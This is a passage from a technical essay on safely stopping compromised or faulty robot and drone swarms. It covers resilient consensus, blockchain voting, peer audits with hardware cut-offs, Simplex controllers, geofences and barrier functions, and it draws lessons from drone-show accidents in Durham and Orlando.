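2. It discards the F highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
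3. It does the same with the lowest of the values below its own.
4. It averages what remains with its own value.

In an example with F = 1, five quadcopters all receive each other's speeds. Four healthy ones fly at 0, 1, 2 and 3 m/s, and the fifth is stuck at 8 m/s. In the first round, every healthy drone discards the 8, and the three that are moving also discard the 0. Their new speeds are 1.5, 2, 2 and 2 m/s, and they settle at 2 m/s. With ordinary averaging, all four would go to 2.8 m/s and then gradually speed up to 8 m/s.

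The stuck drone no longer controls the others, but they haven't stopped. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) defines a safe result as one between the cooperating robots' lowest and highest starting values. If all the healthy drones start at 8 m/s, the only safe result by this definition is 8 m/s.

To bring the swarm to zero, some robots must act as leaders and hold their own value at zero. Usevitch and Panagou prove that this takes at least F + 1 leaders. If F = 1 and the whole swarm is flying at 8 m/s, a single drone that brakes to zero has no effect, because each neighbour discards its speed as an extreme value. This rule protects the swarm from one drone with a jammed throttle, but it also makes the other drones ignore a single drone that has a genuine order to stop.

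### How well connected the swarm has to be

W-MSR also needs a network in which new values can get past the filter. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside its group. According to *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012), W-MSR works if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no healthy robot has more than F compromised neighbours.

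To see why, suppose a robot in the fastest group of healthy robots receives speeds from 2F + 1 slower robots outside the group. It discards F of those speeds, and at most F of the remaining F + 1 come from compromised robots. Its average therefore includes at least one speed from a slower, healthy robot, which slows the faster robot down. The five quadcopters form a 3-robust network, which is just enough for F = 1.

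Having many neighbours does not guarantee agreement. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022), in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control*, describe a network of two equal groups, in which each member hears everyone in its own group and one partner in the other. If 50 drones hover in one group and 50 fly at 8 m/s in the other, with F = 1, every drone discards its partner's speed. The two groups therefore never agree, although each drone has 50 neighbours and no drone is faulty.

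*r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) explains that the condition is somewhat weaker if the whole swarm contains at most F compromised robots and each of them sends the same value to all its neighbours. Radio broadcasts normally meet the second requirement, because every robot in range receives the same value.

Relaying values can also help members reach agreement. In a simulated six-member network in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022), one malicious member prevented agreement when members used only their direct neighbours' values. When they also used values from two hops away, they reached agreement, even though the malicious member passed on false information.

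Usevitch and Panagou require a stronger condition for a stop: every group of non-leaders must contain a robot with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside that group. The group of all non-leaders has only leaders outside it, so at least one robot must hear at least 2F + 1 leaders, or 41 if F = 20. The condition is slightly weaker if the leaders are known to be secure.

*Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) warns that such connectivity may be hard to achieve in practice. Every robot needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours, so a swarm that averages 9.2 neighbours per robot can't use an F above 4. Averaging may help slow a flock gently, but in an emergency, a robot with a verified stop command should set its own speed to zero and ignore its neighbours' speeds.

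### Voting on a blockchain

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep together. It groups entries into blocks, and each block contains a hash of the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. Robots can count votes on it with a smart contract, a program they all run on the same record.

In their 2020 simulations, Strobel and colleagues had 20 robots estimate what share of a floor was white. Up to seven were compromised and always reported zero. Ordinary averaging deteriorated quickly as the number of compromised robots grew, and W-MSR with F = 2 did the same once there were more than three. The robots had an average of 2.4 neighbours, but W-MSR requires at least five when F = 2, so the simulations didn't meet the method's conditions. A single robot that kept inventing new identities defeated both methods.

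The blockchain resisted that attack because each report required a deposit of tokens, and new identities had none. A robot got its deposit back only if its report was close to the shared estimate. When the robots had to decide for themselves that they had reached agreement, the average error with seven compromised robots was about 20 percentage points. After agreeing, they stopped sending reports but kept driving around.

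In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023), Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo repeated the task with up to 24 real robots. With nine of the 24 compromised (37.5%), the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. In simulations with 25% compromised, a swarm of 120 took less than twice as long to agree as a swarm of eight. But new blocks appeared on the blockchain at least 15 seconds apart, and a quadcopter covers 120 m in that time, twice the width of the buffer. The delay did no harm in the experiment because the contract didn't control the robots' movements.

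A partition can also undo a recorded vote. When two groups with conflicting records meet, the robots keep the record with the higher score, drop the other, and put any entries missing from the kept record back in the queue (Pacheco, Strobel and colleagues, 2024, *Toychain*). Some robots may already have stopped because of a vote in the discarded record, so a robot should treat a valid stop as final, whatever happens to the record later.

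### Voting to expel a robot

*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which robots vote to remove other robots from the swarm. Each simulated swarm started with 12 robots, and new ones joined during the run. About every eight minutes, the robots checked each other's recent reports. If at least half of the swarm, and at least five robots, proposed a removal, each eligible robot submitted a list of suspects. After five more blocks on the blockchain, the smart contract removed every robot that appeared on at least half of the lists and had at least five votes.

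Newcomers could vote only after submitting either one or ten valid reports, depending on the setting. When every newcomer was compromised and one report was required, the compromised share rose as high as 100% and stayed high. When ten were required, it peaked at up to 80% but fell below a third by the end. The quorum formula helps explain the difference, because five votes are enough to keep out four compromised voters, but that margin disappears once a fifth can vote.

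The swarm also expelled honest robots, especially when compromised ones sent reports only slightly below the average. One reason was a rule that treated three or more nearly identical reports as a sign of collusion, even though honest robots' reports also become similar as their estimates improve. Losing honest robots could stop the swarm from producing new blocks, and then no further vote could take effect.

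The researchers also ran each of four settings once with real robots, starting with eight and allowing up to 24. The number of robots fell much as it did in matching simulations.

Five blocks take at least 75 seconds, during which a quadcopter at 8 m/s would fly 600 m. If it starts misbehaving just after a check, it could fly another 4 km before the next one.

None of these experiments used a vote to cut a robot's motors. In Strobel and colleagues' studies, compromised robots lost their influence but could keep moving. In the 2026 study, the contract marked a robot as removed, the robot's blockchain software shut down, and the other robots ignored it. The runs with real robots allowed two minutes for removals before replacements joined, which suggests people took the expelled robots away.

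A vote can stop a robot that ignores the result only if the votes reach hardware that can cut the robot's power. A separate chip could store the swarm's public keys and cut the power once it had counted enough validly signed votes to stop. If the votes had to pass through the main controller, however, a compromised robot could withhold them. The chip would therefore need its own radio, or it would have to cut the power unless other robots kept sending their approval.

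## Peer audits with a hardware cut-off

If a robot's own hardware stops it by default, the swarm doesn't have to vote on stopping it. In RoboRebound, by Gandhi and colleagues, every robot has to keep collecting proof from its neighbours that it has followed its program, and a chip disables any robot that runs out of recent proof. Gandhi and colleagues know of no earlier general defence for groups of robots whose compromised members may do anything. They looked at 34 published methods of coordinating robots, for jobs such as warehouse transport and surveillance, and found that a compromised robot could mislead the others in every one.

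### Why copies of the controller don't help

Data centres often use replication to protect against compromised computers. Several computers run the same program, and the system acts on the answer that enough of them give. Hiding the effects of f compromised computers this way typically takes 3f + 1 computers in total.

A moving robot's copies have no good place to run. Somebody who gets hold of the robot can compromise all the copies on board at once. Copies on other robots would have to answer by radio several times a second, and a robot that briefly lost contact with them could crash even without an attack.

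Replication also protects only a system's answers. Servers can outvote a compromised server that gives a wrong answer, but outvoting a compromised robot doesn't stop it from driving into a shelf. In 2021, crashed robots started a fire at a grocery-packing facility in London that caused £35 million in damage, according to *Bounded-Time Detection and Recovery from Faults in Large-Scale, Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gandhi, 2024), the doctoral thesis of RoboRebound's lead author.

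Gandhi and colleagues aim for bounded-time interaction, in which a compromised robot can misbehave only for a fixed time before its hardware disables it.

The idea comes from earlier work on cars and factories. *BTR for CPS*, a project page on that work, explains that physical systems have inertia, so a fault takes time to become a catastrophe. If the system finds and corrects the fault within that time, it needs only f + 1 copies. In a simulated car network under attack, the cruise control misbehaved for only tens of milliseconds. But the computers in a car can check each other's inputs and solve the problem by ignoring the faulty one. A robot can't see what another robot's sensors show, and a runaway robot keeps moving even if the others ignore it.

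### Two chips and a log

RoboRebound adds two small processors to each robot, a sensor chip and an actuator chip. All sensor readings pass through the sensor chip on their way to the main controller, and all motor commands and radio messages pass through the actuator chip. The main controller has to be reprogrammable because missions differ, but the two chips run permanent software, so an attacker who takes over the main controller can't change their software.

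The main controller keeps a log of its sensor readings, motor commands and messages. Without the chips, a compromised controller could easily falsify this log. For example, it could move the robot left and record a false strong wind from the right to explain the movement. It could also log the correct motor commands while sending different ones.

The chips prevent this by keeping a running hash of everything that passes through them. Each new entry dᵢ changes the hash to

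hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ dᵢ)

where ‖ means that the two are joined end to end. Changing, removing or reordering any entry changes every later hash. On request, the chip seals the latest hash with a code calculated from a secret key that the main controller doesn't have. The controller can still write a false log, but the log won't match the sealed hash. Since the chips store only hashes, they need very little memory.

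### How an audit works

1. The robot asks its actuator chip for an audit request. The request names one neighbour and contains the chip's current timer reading.
2. The robot sends the neighbour this request, a snapshot of its controller's state at the last successful audit, the log since then and the sealed hashes. It also sends the tokens with which earlier auditors approved the snapshot.
3. The neighbour loads the snapshot into its own copy of the control program and feeds in the logged inputs. It compares the resulting commands and messages with the logged ones, and recalculates the hashes.
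4. If everything matches, the neighbour's actuator chip issues a token for that robot with the original timer reading. If anything differs, the neighbour ignores the request.
5. The robot passes the token to its own actuator chip, which regularly counts the tokens that are still valid. If too few auditors have signed recently, the chip erases its key for the mission and puts the robot into its safe state.

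In RoboRebound, the auditor doesn't have to warn anyone or convince other robots, and blocking messages can only make the cut-off happen sooner. Compromised robots may, by contrast, refuse to forward accusations in the blocklist protocol by Wardega and colleagues.

RoboRebound's audit also has no threshold for an attacker to stay under, because any difference from the replay fails the audit. Its criterion can therefore be public. In the voting system by Zakir and colleagues, robots hide their criteria for suspecting each other, because an attacker who knew them could send reports that were only slightly wrong.

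The chip also limits how often a robot can request audits. Otherwise compromised robots could keep the others so busy that healthy robots couldn't get their own tokens in time.

### How many accomplices an attacker needs

The designer chooses f_max, the maximum number of compromised robots the swarm should withstand. Each robot then needs valid tokens from f_max + 1 different auditors.

With f_max = 3, a robot needs four tokens. If it misbehaves and has three accomplices, they can give it three tokens without checking anything. The fourth has to come from an honest robot, which replays the log, finds the discrepancy and withholds its token. The old tokens then expire, and the chip disables the robot. With a fourth accomplice, the robot could misbehave for as long as the accomplices kept signing.

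The chips do not issue a robot a token for itself, so the attacker in this example needs five compromised robots, the runaway and four accomplices. Those five could keep each other running until their batteries ran out. Gandhi and colleagues simulated an attack on 125 robots in which ten were compromised, so a defence would have needed f_max = 10 and 11 tokens for each robot.

### How far a robot gets before the cut-off

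The chip disables a robot within one token lifetime of when it first misbehaves. Because each audit takes time, the lifetime has to be longer than the interval between audits, which was 4 seconds in most of the simulations. A robot moving at 8 m/s, the speed Gandhi and colleagues give for the online grocer Ocado's warehouse robots, could therefore travel more than 32 m before the chip disables it, although in a warehouse it would probably collide with something sooner.

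A quadcopter in the running example that loses power at an altitude of 60 m takes 3.5 seconds to reach the ground and, ignoring air resistance, travels another 28 m forward as it falls. This brings the total distance to at least 60 m, the entire width of the buffer.

More frequent audits would help and seem feasible. Auditing every second would reduce the minimum distance before the power cut to 8 m. The audit traffic would hardly change, because each log entry goes to f_max + 1 auditors whatever the interval. The chips would have more work, with the worst-case load on the actuator chip rising from about 17% to at most 70%.

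### What ran on hardware and what was simulated

Gandhi and colleagues built the two chips into SecBot, a small wheeled robot from their laboratory. Each chip costs about €3 and runs at 50 MHz. The software takes 106 lines of C on the sensor chip and 145 on the actuator chip, short enough for people to check line by line.

They timed the chips' functions and multiplied the times by the number of calls expected in the worst case, with ten neighbours, f_max = 3 and an audit every 4 seconds. The load was 5.99% for the sensor chip and 17.28% for the actuator chip, which shows that very cheap hardware can handle the work. The results don't show how quickly a real robot would be stopped, because the audits between robots and the attacks were only simulated.

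The simulated swarms had 16 to 324 robots, spaced 4 to 64 m apart. No robots crashed, and no healthy robot lost its permission to run. At constant spacing, the overhead per robot levelled off as the swarm grew, because each robot deals only with its neighbours.

In a flock of 25 robots, each robot's log grew by about 0.8 kB a second. Sending it to four auditors takes about 26 kbit/s per robot, which is well over 100 times the traffic needed for flocking but still little for Wi-Fi.

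In the simulated attack, the researchers sent 25 robots towards a destination and compromised one after 15 seconds. It impersonated other robots and reported them as standing in the way. Without RoboRebound, the healthy robots were still keeping their distance from the destination when the run ended at 150 seconds. With RoboRebound, the attacker briefly disturbed the formation, failed its audits and was soon disabled. The others ended up roughly where they would have been without an attack. Gandhi and colleagues present this run as an illustration and base their security claim on the argument about tokens.

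Audit messages would probably be harder to send over real radios than over the simulated ones. SecBot's radio can hold only 66 bytes at a time, so it would have to split a 2 kB audit message into 31 pieces. If 10% of the pieces get lost, as in the running example, all 31 arrive only 4% of the time. The radio software doesn't acknowledge what it receives, so a real swarm would need some way to resend missing pieces before the tokens expire.

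### When healthy robots lose their auditors

A healthy robot that can't reach enough auditors stops as well. In a sparse swarm this could happen often, even if no messages get lost. Suppose 100 robots are scattered at random with an average of 9.2 neighbours each, the density that almost guarantees a connected network, and only direct neighbours act as auditors:

| f_max | Tokens needed | Robots with too few neighbours |
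|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 68 |

Protecting this swarm against ten compromised robots would stop two thirds of it at once. The rest might then stop too, because a disabled robot can't issue tokens. Its chip also blocks its radio, so it can't relay messages such as stop commands. Tokens last only seconds, so moving robots may not meet enough new neighbours in time. The designer has to pack the robots more densely, relay audit requests over several hops or accept a lower f_max.

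Attackers can worsen the shortage by refusing to audit, or by surrounding healthy robots one at a time. Gandhi and colleagues expect a surrounded robot to reach others farther away, and cite outdoor flights in which nearly all messages got through at up to 20 m. But in outdoor flights by Phillips and colleagues, each drone received only about 60% of its messages.

Cai and Phan, who both worked on RoboRebound, have since studied a similar problem in railways and power grids. Their paper *GeoShield* (2025) rates RoboRebound's ability to keep healthy machines running as limited. It points out that compromised machines can force healthy ones into safe mode by delaying or dropping messages, which looks just like a bad connection. GeoShield distinguishes deliberate interference from a bad connection by comparing messages sent at almost the same time between the same places. If one arrives much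 later than the other, somebody has probably held it back. A machine that delays or drops too many messages is temporarily excluded from communication between regions.

GeoShield needs no special chips, but it would be hard to use in a swarm. It relies on dedicated networks with nearly constant delays, whereas delays in a swarm can change between two messages if a drone flies behind a building. It also protects against compromised computers but assumes that motors and sensors work. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) still lists recovery time and how far a compromise spreads between robots among the topics that need research.

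### What replay cannot catch

Replay shows whether the main controller sent the right commands for the inputs it received. If a quadcopter's throttle jams, the controller still sends the right commands, so the drone passes its audits even though the motor no longer responds. A drone with a faulty position sensor also passes while flying in the wrong direction, because its commands are correct for the faulty reading. The cut-off can stop these drones only if something other than the audits detects the fault and triggers it.

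Peer audits also miss software bugs, because the auditors run the same program as the robot they audit. A bug that sends every drone into a wall would pass every audit as correct behaviour.

The program also has to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Many control programs are, but a controller built on an AI model may not be. If it isn't, auditors would either flag healthy robots as faulty or have to tolerate differences that an attacker could exploit.

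The small chips can't keep up with sensors that produce a lot of data, such as laser scanners. A robot with such sensors would need more powerful trusted processors, whose longer programs would be harder to check. Designing the chips into a new robot is also much easier than adding them to an existing one.

Gandhi and colleagues exclude attackers who open the robot and tamper with its chips, arguing that this takes time, skill and equipment. That is fair for a brief break-in at a storage room, but less convincing for military drones that an enemy can capture and take to a laboratory. All the robots also share one master key. An attacker who extracted it from a single chip could derive the key for each new mission and forge tokens from any robot, which would make f_max meaningless.

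Checking robots before they start doesn't close this gap. *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets via Hardware Attestation* (2026) describes fitting a small wheeled robot with a security chip that proves its identity before it joins the fleet. The check adds 314 ms at startup. It can keep out robots from outside the fleet, but a robot that somebody reprograms during the mission still has a valid identity.

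### Using audits to enforce a stop command

RoboRebound could also help with stop commands, although Gandhi and colleagues don't discuss this. The actuator chip adds every incoming message except audit traffic to its running hash. Suppose the program requires a robot to brake when it receives a valid stop command. If a compromised robot flies on and includes the command in its log, the replay exposes its disobedience. If it omits the command, the hashes don't match. In both cases the robot fails its audits and the chip disables it.

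A robot that never received the stop command would pass an audit, but its neighbours could stop it by refusing to audit it. Suppose every robot that obeys the command also stops issuing tokens. With f_max = 3, each robot still running needs tokens from four others. If no more than four robots in the swarm have missed the command or are compromised, none of them can collect four tokens, and all of them stop within one token lifetime.

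Withholding tokens could greatly improve the chance of stopping the whole swarm. If each of 100 robots has a 1% chance of being out of reach for the whole broadcast, the command has only about a 37% chance of reaching them all, but a 99.7% chance of missing at most four. If no robot is compromised and every cut-off works, withholding tokens would stop the robots the command missed in nearly every case.

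Peer audits alone wouldn't stop an isolated group of 40 drones that keep auditing each other, so each drone's chip would also need a timer that only the operator can extend. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) describes such a timer for small networked devices. The timer resets the device unless a central hub signs a fresh ticket.

### Simplex, a simple controller in reserve

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that running copies of a program gives little protection against design faults, because all the copies share them. The backup should therefore work differently from the original. The Simplex architecture, which engineers first developed for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems, follows this principle. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

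- a complex controller that performs well but may be unsafe
- a simple controller that engineers have designed to keep the system safe
- a monitor that decides which of them is in charge

The monitor has to hand over control while the simple controller can still recover. The quadcopter in the running example needs 13.3 m to react and brake, so the handover has to happen at least that far from an obstacle. Simplex can prevent a collision that RoboRebound would detect only afterwards. This works whether the cause is an attack or a bug, as long as the monitor, the simple controller and the sensors they use are sound.

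Engineers have to prove which situations the simple controller can recover from. If their proof misses some of these situations, the monitor takes over more often than necessary, much like a false stop. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem for mobile robots by choosing among several safe controllers as conditions change. The system stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults and when a robot's main controller had learned by imitation.

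*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) extends the Simplex approach to groups. Gandhi and colleagues object that this approach requires a trustworthy safety controller for each application, whereas their chips work with any deterministic program. A safety controller that avoids collisions using positions reported by neighbours could also be misled by false reports. Simplex protects against an attacker only if the monitor and the simple controller run where the attacker can't change them.

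*Securing Real-Time Internet-of-Things* (2017) describes a drone that avoids this last problem with a separate hardware timer. The timer restarts the drone at intervals, and an attacker who has taken over the main controller can't prevent it. For a short time after each restart, only trusted code runs. A safety controller steers the drone back if necessary, and the trusted code schedules the next restart to happen before the drone could reach a danger zone.

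A drone with such a timer needs no auditors, so losing contact with its neighbours doesn't stop it. But the attacker may regain control after each restart and can then send false messages until the next one. The drone stays in the air unless the trusted code also checks for a stop command and lands it.

RoboRebound can be combined with Simplex by making its safe state a simpler controller instead of a power cut. A quadcopter could carry a third trusted processor that only lands the drone when its tokens run out. This would avoid both the fall from 60 m and a grace period in which a compromised controller could keep flying the drone. But the landing program would need its own access to the motion sensors and would probably be much longer than the 145 lines of code on the actuator chip.

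## Geofences

A geofence is a boundary, stored on the drone, that triggers a response when the drone gets too close to it. Because it checks position, it can catch a drone with a jammed throttle, which can pass every peer audit because its controller still sends the right commands. It needs no operator, votes or neighbours, so it also works on a drone that has lost all contact. However, it does nothing about a drone that misbehaves inside the boundary.

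A geofence repeats four steps several times a second:

1. The drone estimates its position, usually from satellite signals and motion sensors.
2. It tests whether that position is inside the boundary. For a polygon, it can draw a straight line outwards from the position and count how often the line crosses the boundary. An odd number means the drone is inside.
3. It compares its distance from the boundary with a margin.
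4. If the distance is smaller than the margin, it responds by warning the pilot, braking, landing or cutting the power.

### How wide the margin has to be

The drone may be closer to the boundary than it calculates, it takes time to react, and it needs room to stop. The margin is therefore

margin = position error + v × reaction time + stopping distance

A quadcopter that brakes has a stopping distance of v²/2a. With a position error of 3 m, the running example needs 3 + 8 + 5.3 = 16.3 m.

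A drone whose power is cut keeps its forward speed while it falls. From a height h, the fall takes √(2h/g) seconds, where g is 9.81 m/s², so the drone travels

v√(2h/g)

before it hits the ground. At 8 m/s and 60 m, this is about 28 m. If the drone is climbing at 5 m/s when the power goes, it travels about 4 m further.

The formula leaves out air resistance and wind. In *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*, Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020) describe how NASA engineers measured their effects by cutting the motor power of two drones. In a 6-knot wind, one drone landed 3.1 m farther than the formula predicted, and in an 8-knot wind, the other landed 6.1 m farther. Air resistance had slowed their fall to about 17 m/s, which gave the wind more time to carry them. The engineers concluded that a drone falling from 30 m drifts about 0.57 m farther for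 each knot of tailwind.

If this drift is proportional to height, as they assumed, a 15-knot tailwind adds about 17 m from 60 m. That is a rough extrapolation from two falls at lower speeds. The table applies it to a swarm that has to stay inside a circle of 125 m radius, and takes 0.55 seconds, the interval at which NASA's device repeats its calculation, as the reaction time for a power cut:

| Response | Margin | Share of the circle left for flying |
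|---|---|---|
| Braking | 16.3 m | 76% |
| Power cut, without wind or drag | 35 m | 51% |
| Power cut, 15-knot tailwind | 53 m | 34% |

An operator who can keep people out of a 60 m buffer can put the margin there and use the whole circle.

### A fence outside the autopilot

Most commercial geofences run on the same processor and operating system as the autopilot, so if the autopilot freezes or an attacker reprograms it, the fence may fail too. Young, Dill and colleagues, in *SAFEGUARD*, consider this shared design a weakness because it is hard to establish how reliable such a fence is. They also note that most fences depend on satellite positioning alone.

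A geofence can fail without any attack. In Durham, England, in March 2025, one of 540 light-show drones climbed out of its fence to 196 m, where its motors cut automatically. It landed in a hedge 50 m beyond the 60 m-wide safety zone. *Uvify IFO* (2025), a bulletin from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, reports that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's position and altitude estimates. The controller calculated that the drone was descending and applied more thrust. If the fence used the same estimates, that would explain why it acted so late.

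The height made the overshoot worse. A fall from 196 m takes at least 6.3 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds from 60 m. The British rule requires the buffer to be as wide as the flying area is high, which protects people only if the drones stay below the ceiling.

NASA's Safeguard is a separate unit with its own position sensors. Like the Simplex architecture, it uses a simple device to limit a complicated one. It calculates three boundaries, and the drone must never cross the outermost, or hard, boundary. The terminate boundary is set inside the hard boundary by the greatest distance the drone could travel after losing power. The warning boundary is further in, so the autopilot has a chance to turn the drone round first. The terminate and warning boundaries move as the drone's speed and height change. For example, a drone falling from 30 m would travel 5 m horizontally at 2 m/s and 15 m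 at 6 m/s, ignoring drag.

Safeguard checks each position with two different mathematical methods, and its developers used formal proof to verify the software that does this. In one series of flights, they flew a drone repeatedly across a boundary with the unit connected to nothing else. Safeguard produced no false alarms and missed no crossings.

A drone then flew at 8 m/s towards a no-fly zone. With everything working, the autopilot backed away at the warning three times as the drone retried its route. In another flight, the autopilot imitated a runaway by ignoring all commands, including the warning, and Safeguard triggered a landing before the drone reached the zone. That flight was a weaker test than it sounds, because a drone that Safeguard can land still has working motors and something to control them.

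Geuther and colleagues tested the stronger response by connecting Safeguard to an explosive wire cutter on the motors' power cable. In eight preparatory flights, the termination signal lit a lamp or cut a dummy wire. They then armed the cutter on two drones. One flew towards the boundary as planned, lost power and came down inside it.

On the other flight, the drone surged upwards when the operator switched to automatic flight, and the autopilot began an emergency landing without holding its position. The wind carried the drone towards the boundary while the safety pilot tried to regain control. Safeguard cut the power, and the drone fell inside the boundary. This flight is probably the best evidence for an independent fence, because nobody had staged the fault.

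The evidence covers only two power cuts, both at about 5 m/s or less and on drones flying alone. A relay inside Safeguard opens to signal a termination, but the cutter needs an electric current to fire, so if its battery is flat, the motors keep running. The engineers considered a high-power relay instead, but found it would be large, heavy and likely to overheat.

### Loss and falsification of position

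Satellite signals are weak, so buildings can block or reflect them and a jammer can overpower them. A drone that loses its position can't calculate its distance from the fence. Without a position, it also drifts with the wind, even if it starts landing at once. In NASA's unplanned test, the drone was moving sideways at about 4.5 m/s when it lost power. A quadcopter that drifted at that speed while descending from 60 m at 2 m/s would land 135 m away, more than twice the width of the buffer.

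Motion sensors can limit the drift for a short time. A constant error b in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. With an error of 0.1 m/s², the drone would be 5 m off after 10 seconds and 45 m off after the 30 seconds it needs to land. It would barely stay inside the buffer, and only if it started landing immediately.

Safeguard has a stricter rule. The version that Geuther and colleagues flew cut the drone's power if either of its two satellite position sources failed or if the two disagreed too much. That makes sense for one drone over an empty field, but the drones in a swarm of 100 all rely on the same satellites, so one jammer could make every drone fall. A swarm would need a gentler first response, such as landing by motion sensors, keeping the power cut as a backup.

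False satellite signals are worse than missing ones, because the fence keeps running but checks the wrong position. Comparing two satellite receivers doesn't help much if both receive the same false signals. The earlier version of Safeguard that Young and colleagues tested also used radio signals from a local network of ground transmitters, which offers better protection, but only where the transmitters have been installed. Comparing satellite positions with motion sensor readings can reveal a sudden jump, but a slow shift is harder to distinguish from ordinary sensor error.

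A drone can also get its position wrong without being attacked. In December 2025, a fault in the navigation module of an experimental fixed-wing drone caused it to fly through its geofence over Salisbury Plain, a British military training area. The team ended the flight after confirming that the drone was over safe ground. According to the AAIB, the operator has since added a fallback to other navigation sources.

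### Barrier functions

An ordinary geofence interrupts the flight only when the drone reaches the margin. A control barrier function slows the drone gradually so it never reaches the boundary. Control engineers such as Aaron Ames developed the modern version in the 2010s.

Let b be a quantity that is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge. The simplest choice is the distance to the fence. The controller may choose any movement that satisfies

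db/dt ≥ −αb

where α is a constant that the designer picks. The closer the drone is to the fence, the more slowly it may approach. If it obeys this rule from a starting distance b₀, its distance after t seconds is at least b₀e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

With α = 0.5 per second, a quadcopter may approach the fence at 8 m/s from 16 m away, at 4 m/s from 8 m and at 1 m/s from 2 m. To follow this limit, it must decelerate at α times its speed, which is at most 4 m/s² and within its braking capacity of 6 m/s². With α = 1, it would need to decelerate at 8 m/s², and the guarantee would fail.

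At each step, the swarm's program outputs a velocity, and a filter replaces it with the nearest velocity that satisfies the rule. Near a straight fence, the filter reduces only the part of the motion that points at the fence, so the drone can still fly along the fence. Each drone can do this using only its own position. The designer can add similar rules for the distance between each pair of drones, but then each drone also needs its neighbours' positions.

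The guarantee is a mathematical proof, and it holds only while its assumptions do:

- The position has to be right, or wrong by no more than a known amount. The designer can cover a 3 m error and a 1-second delay by moving the calculated fence 11 m inwards. A drone with a position error of 50 m can still cross the real one.
- The motors have to produce the motion that the filter asks for. A jammed throttle breaks this assumption, and so does a wind stronger than the drone can fly against.
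- A permitted velocity has to exist. A drone caught between the fence and a crowd of neighbours may have no movement that satisfies every rule, and its controller then has to break one of them.
- The filter has to run. An attacker who controls the main processor can simply remove it.

Barrier functions work well for keeping healthy drones inside a region, but they give little protection against unresponsive ones, which need an independent unit that can cut their power. The two methods work well together because drones that slow down early will rarely trigger a power cut by mistake.

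### Fences that move with the swarm

A swarm that searches a coastline or follows a vehicle needs a fence that moves with it. A shrinking fence can also gather the swarm. If the radius of the permitted circle shrinks at 1 m/s, the barrier rule makes every drone at its edge move inwards at 1 m/s or faster.

The geofence can shrink only so far before the drones inside it are too crowded. Shrinking the circle from a radius of 125 m to 25 m would take 100 seconds and leave 100 drones at one height with an average spacing of about 4.4 m. Balázs and colleagues found that traffic flowed best at a spacing of about 27.5 m. The drones would have to spread out over several heights or land in batches, and they can also get in each other's way while landing.

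It is hard to ensure that every drone knows where the fence is. If the operator broadcasts the fence's position, a drone that has lost contact will keep using an old one. If the drones centre the fence on the average of their reported positions, a compromised drone can move it. In a swarm of 100, one drone that reports a false position 10 km away shifts the average by 100 m. Using the median instead would prevent this attack.

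A timetable loaded before take-off avoids both problems, because each drone needs only a clock. But the clock must be accurate. One that runs 2% slow would lose 24 seconds over a 20-minute flight, leaving a fence that moves at 2 m/s out of place by 48 m. A timetable also can't respond to anything unexpected. It seems wise to surround any moving fence with a fixed one, set well inside the area that the drones could reach on a full battery.

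### The Orlando drone show

The drone show at Lake Eola in Orlando on 21 December 2024 is the best-documented case of a misplaced geofence. Sky Elements, which ran the show, laid out 500 drones on a small peninsula. Each weighed about 1 kg and was the same model as the drone that escaped in Durham.

About five drones did not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, and with about five minutes to go they had connected all 500 drones and restarted the fleet. They removed the two drones that still showed faults, but the file with the final flight paths had never been sent, according to the NTSB's preliminary report.

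The drones rose unevenly. As they lit up and moved towards their first picture, some collided, and many fell. One flew towards the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the boy needed open-heart surgery. Investigators and the company later accounted for about 48 affected drones, five of them believed lost in the lake.

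The NTSB later found that the probable cause of the collisions was the pilot's failure to position the centre of the show over the launch site, according to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026). The pilot had entered a centre about 5 m from the right place, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, some of which crossed during take-off. When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change.

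The pilot had also entered the wrong heading, which rotated the show by about 7° and brought it about 18 m closer to the spectators. A 7° rotation moves any point by about 12% of its distance from the centre, so the shift is largest at the outer edge, where the fence is. Because the fence rotated with the show, a drone could be inside its fence and still be dangerously close to the crowd.

The fence setting made this worse. Twelve days earlier, the company had reduced its standard fence buffer from 5 m to 1 m, but the pilot's laptop still had the old value. The larger buffer was less safe, presumably because it let drones stray further from their planned area before the fence acted. Neither setting alone would contain a falling drone, since a drone that loses power at a height of 60 m lands about 7 m away even if it is moving at only 2 m/s. The empty ground between the fence and the audience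 has to be wide enough to cover the remaining distance, and the errors had already narrowed it.

Even reliable electronics cannot detect that a geofence has been set in the wrong place. Someone has to check the fence against the real site, for example by carrying a drone to the front row of the audience and confirming that it registers as outside the fence. The NTSB found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to verify the settings. The company has since added such a check, along with more setup time and training.

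The pilot let the show continue because pausing it seemed riskier, and the decision worked out. That doesn't prove continuing was safer, since the crew didn't yet know why the drones had collided.

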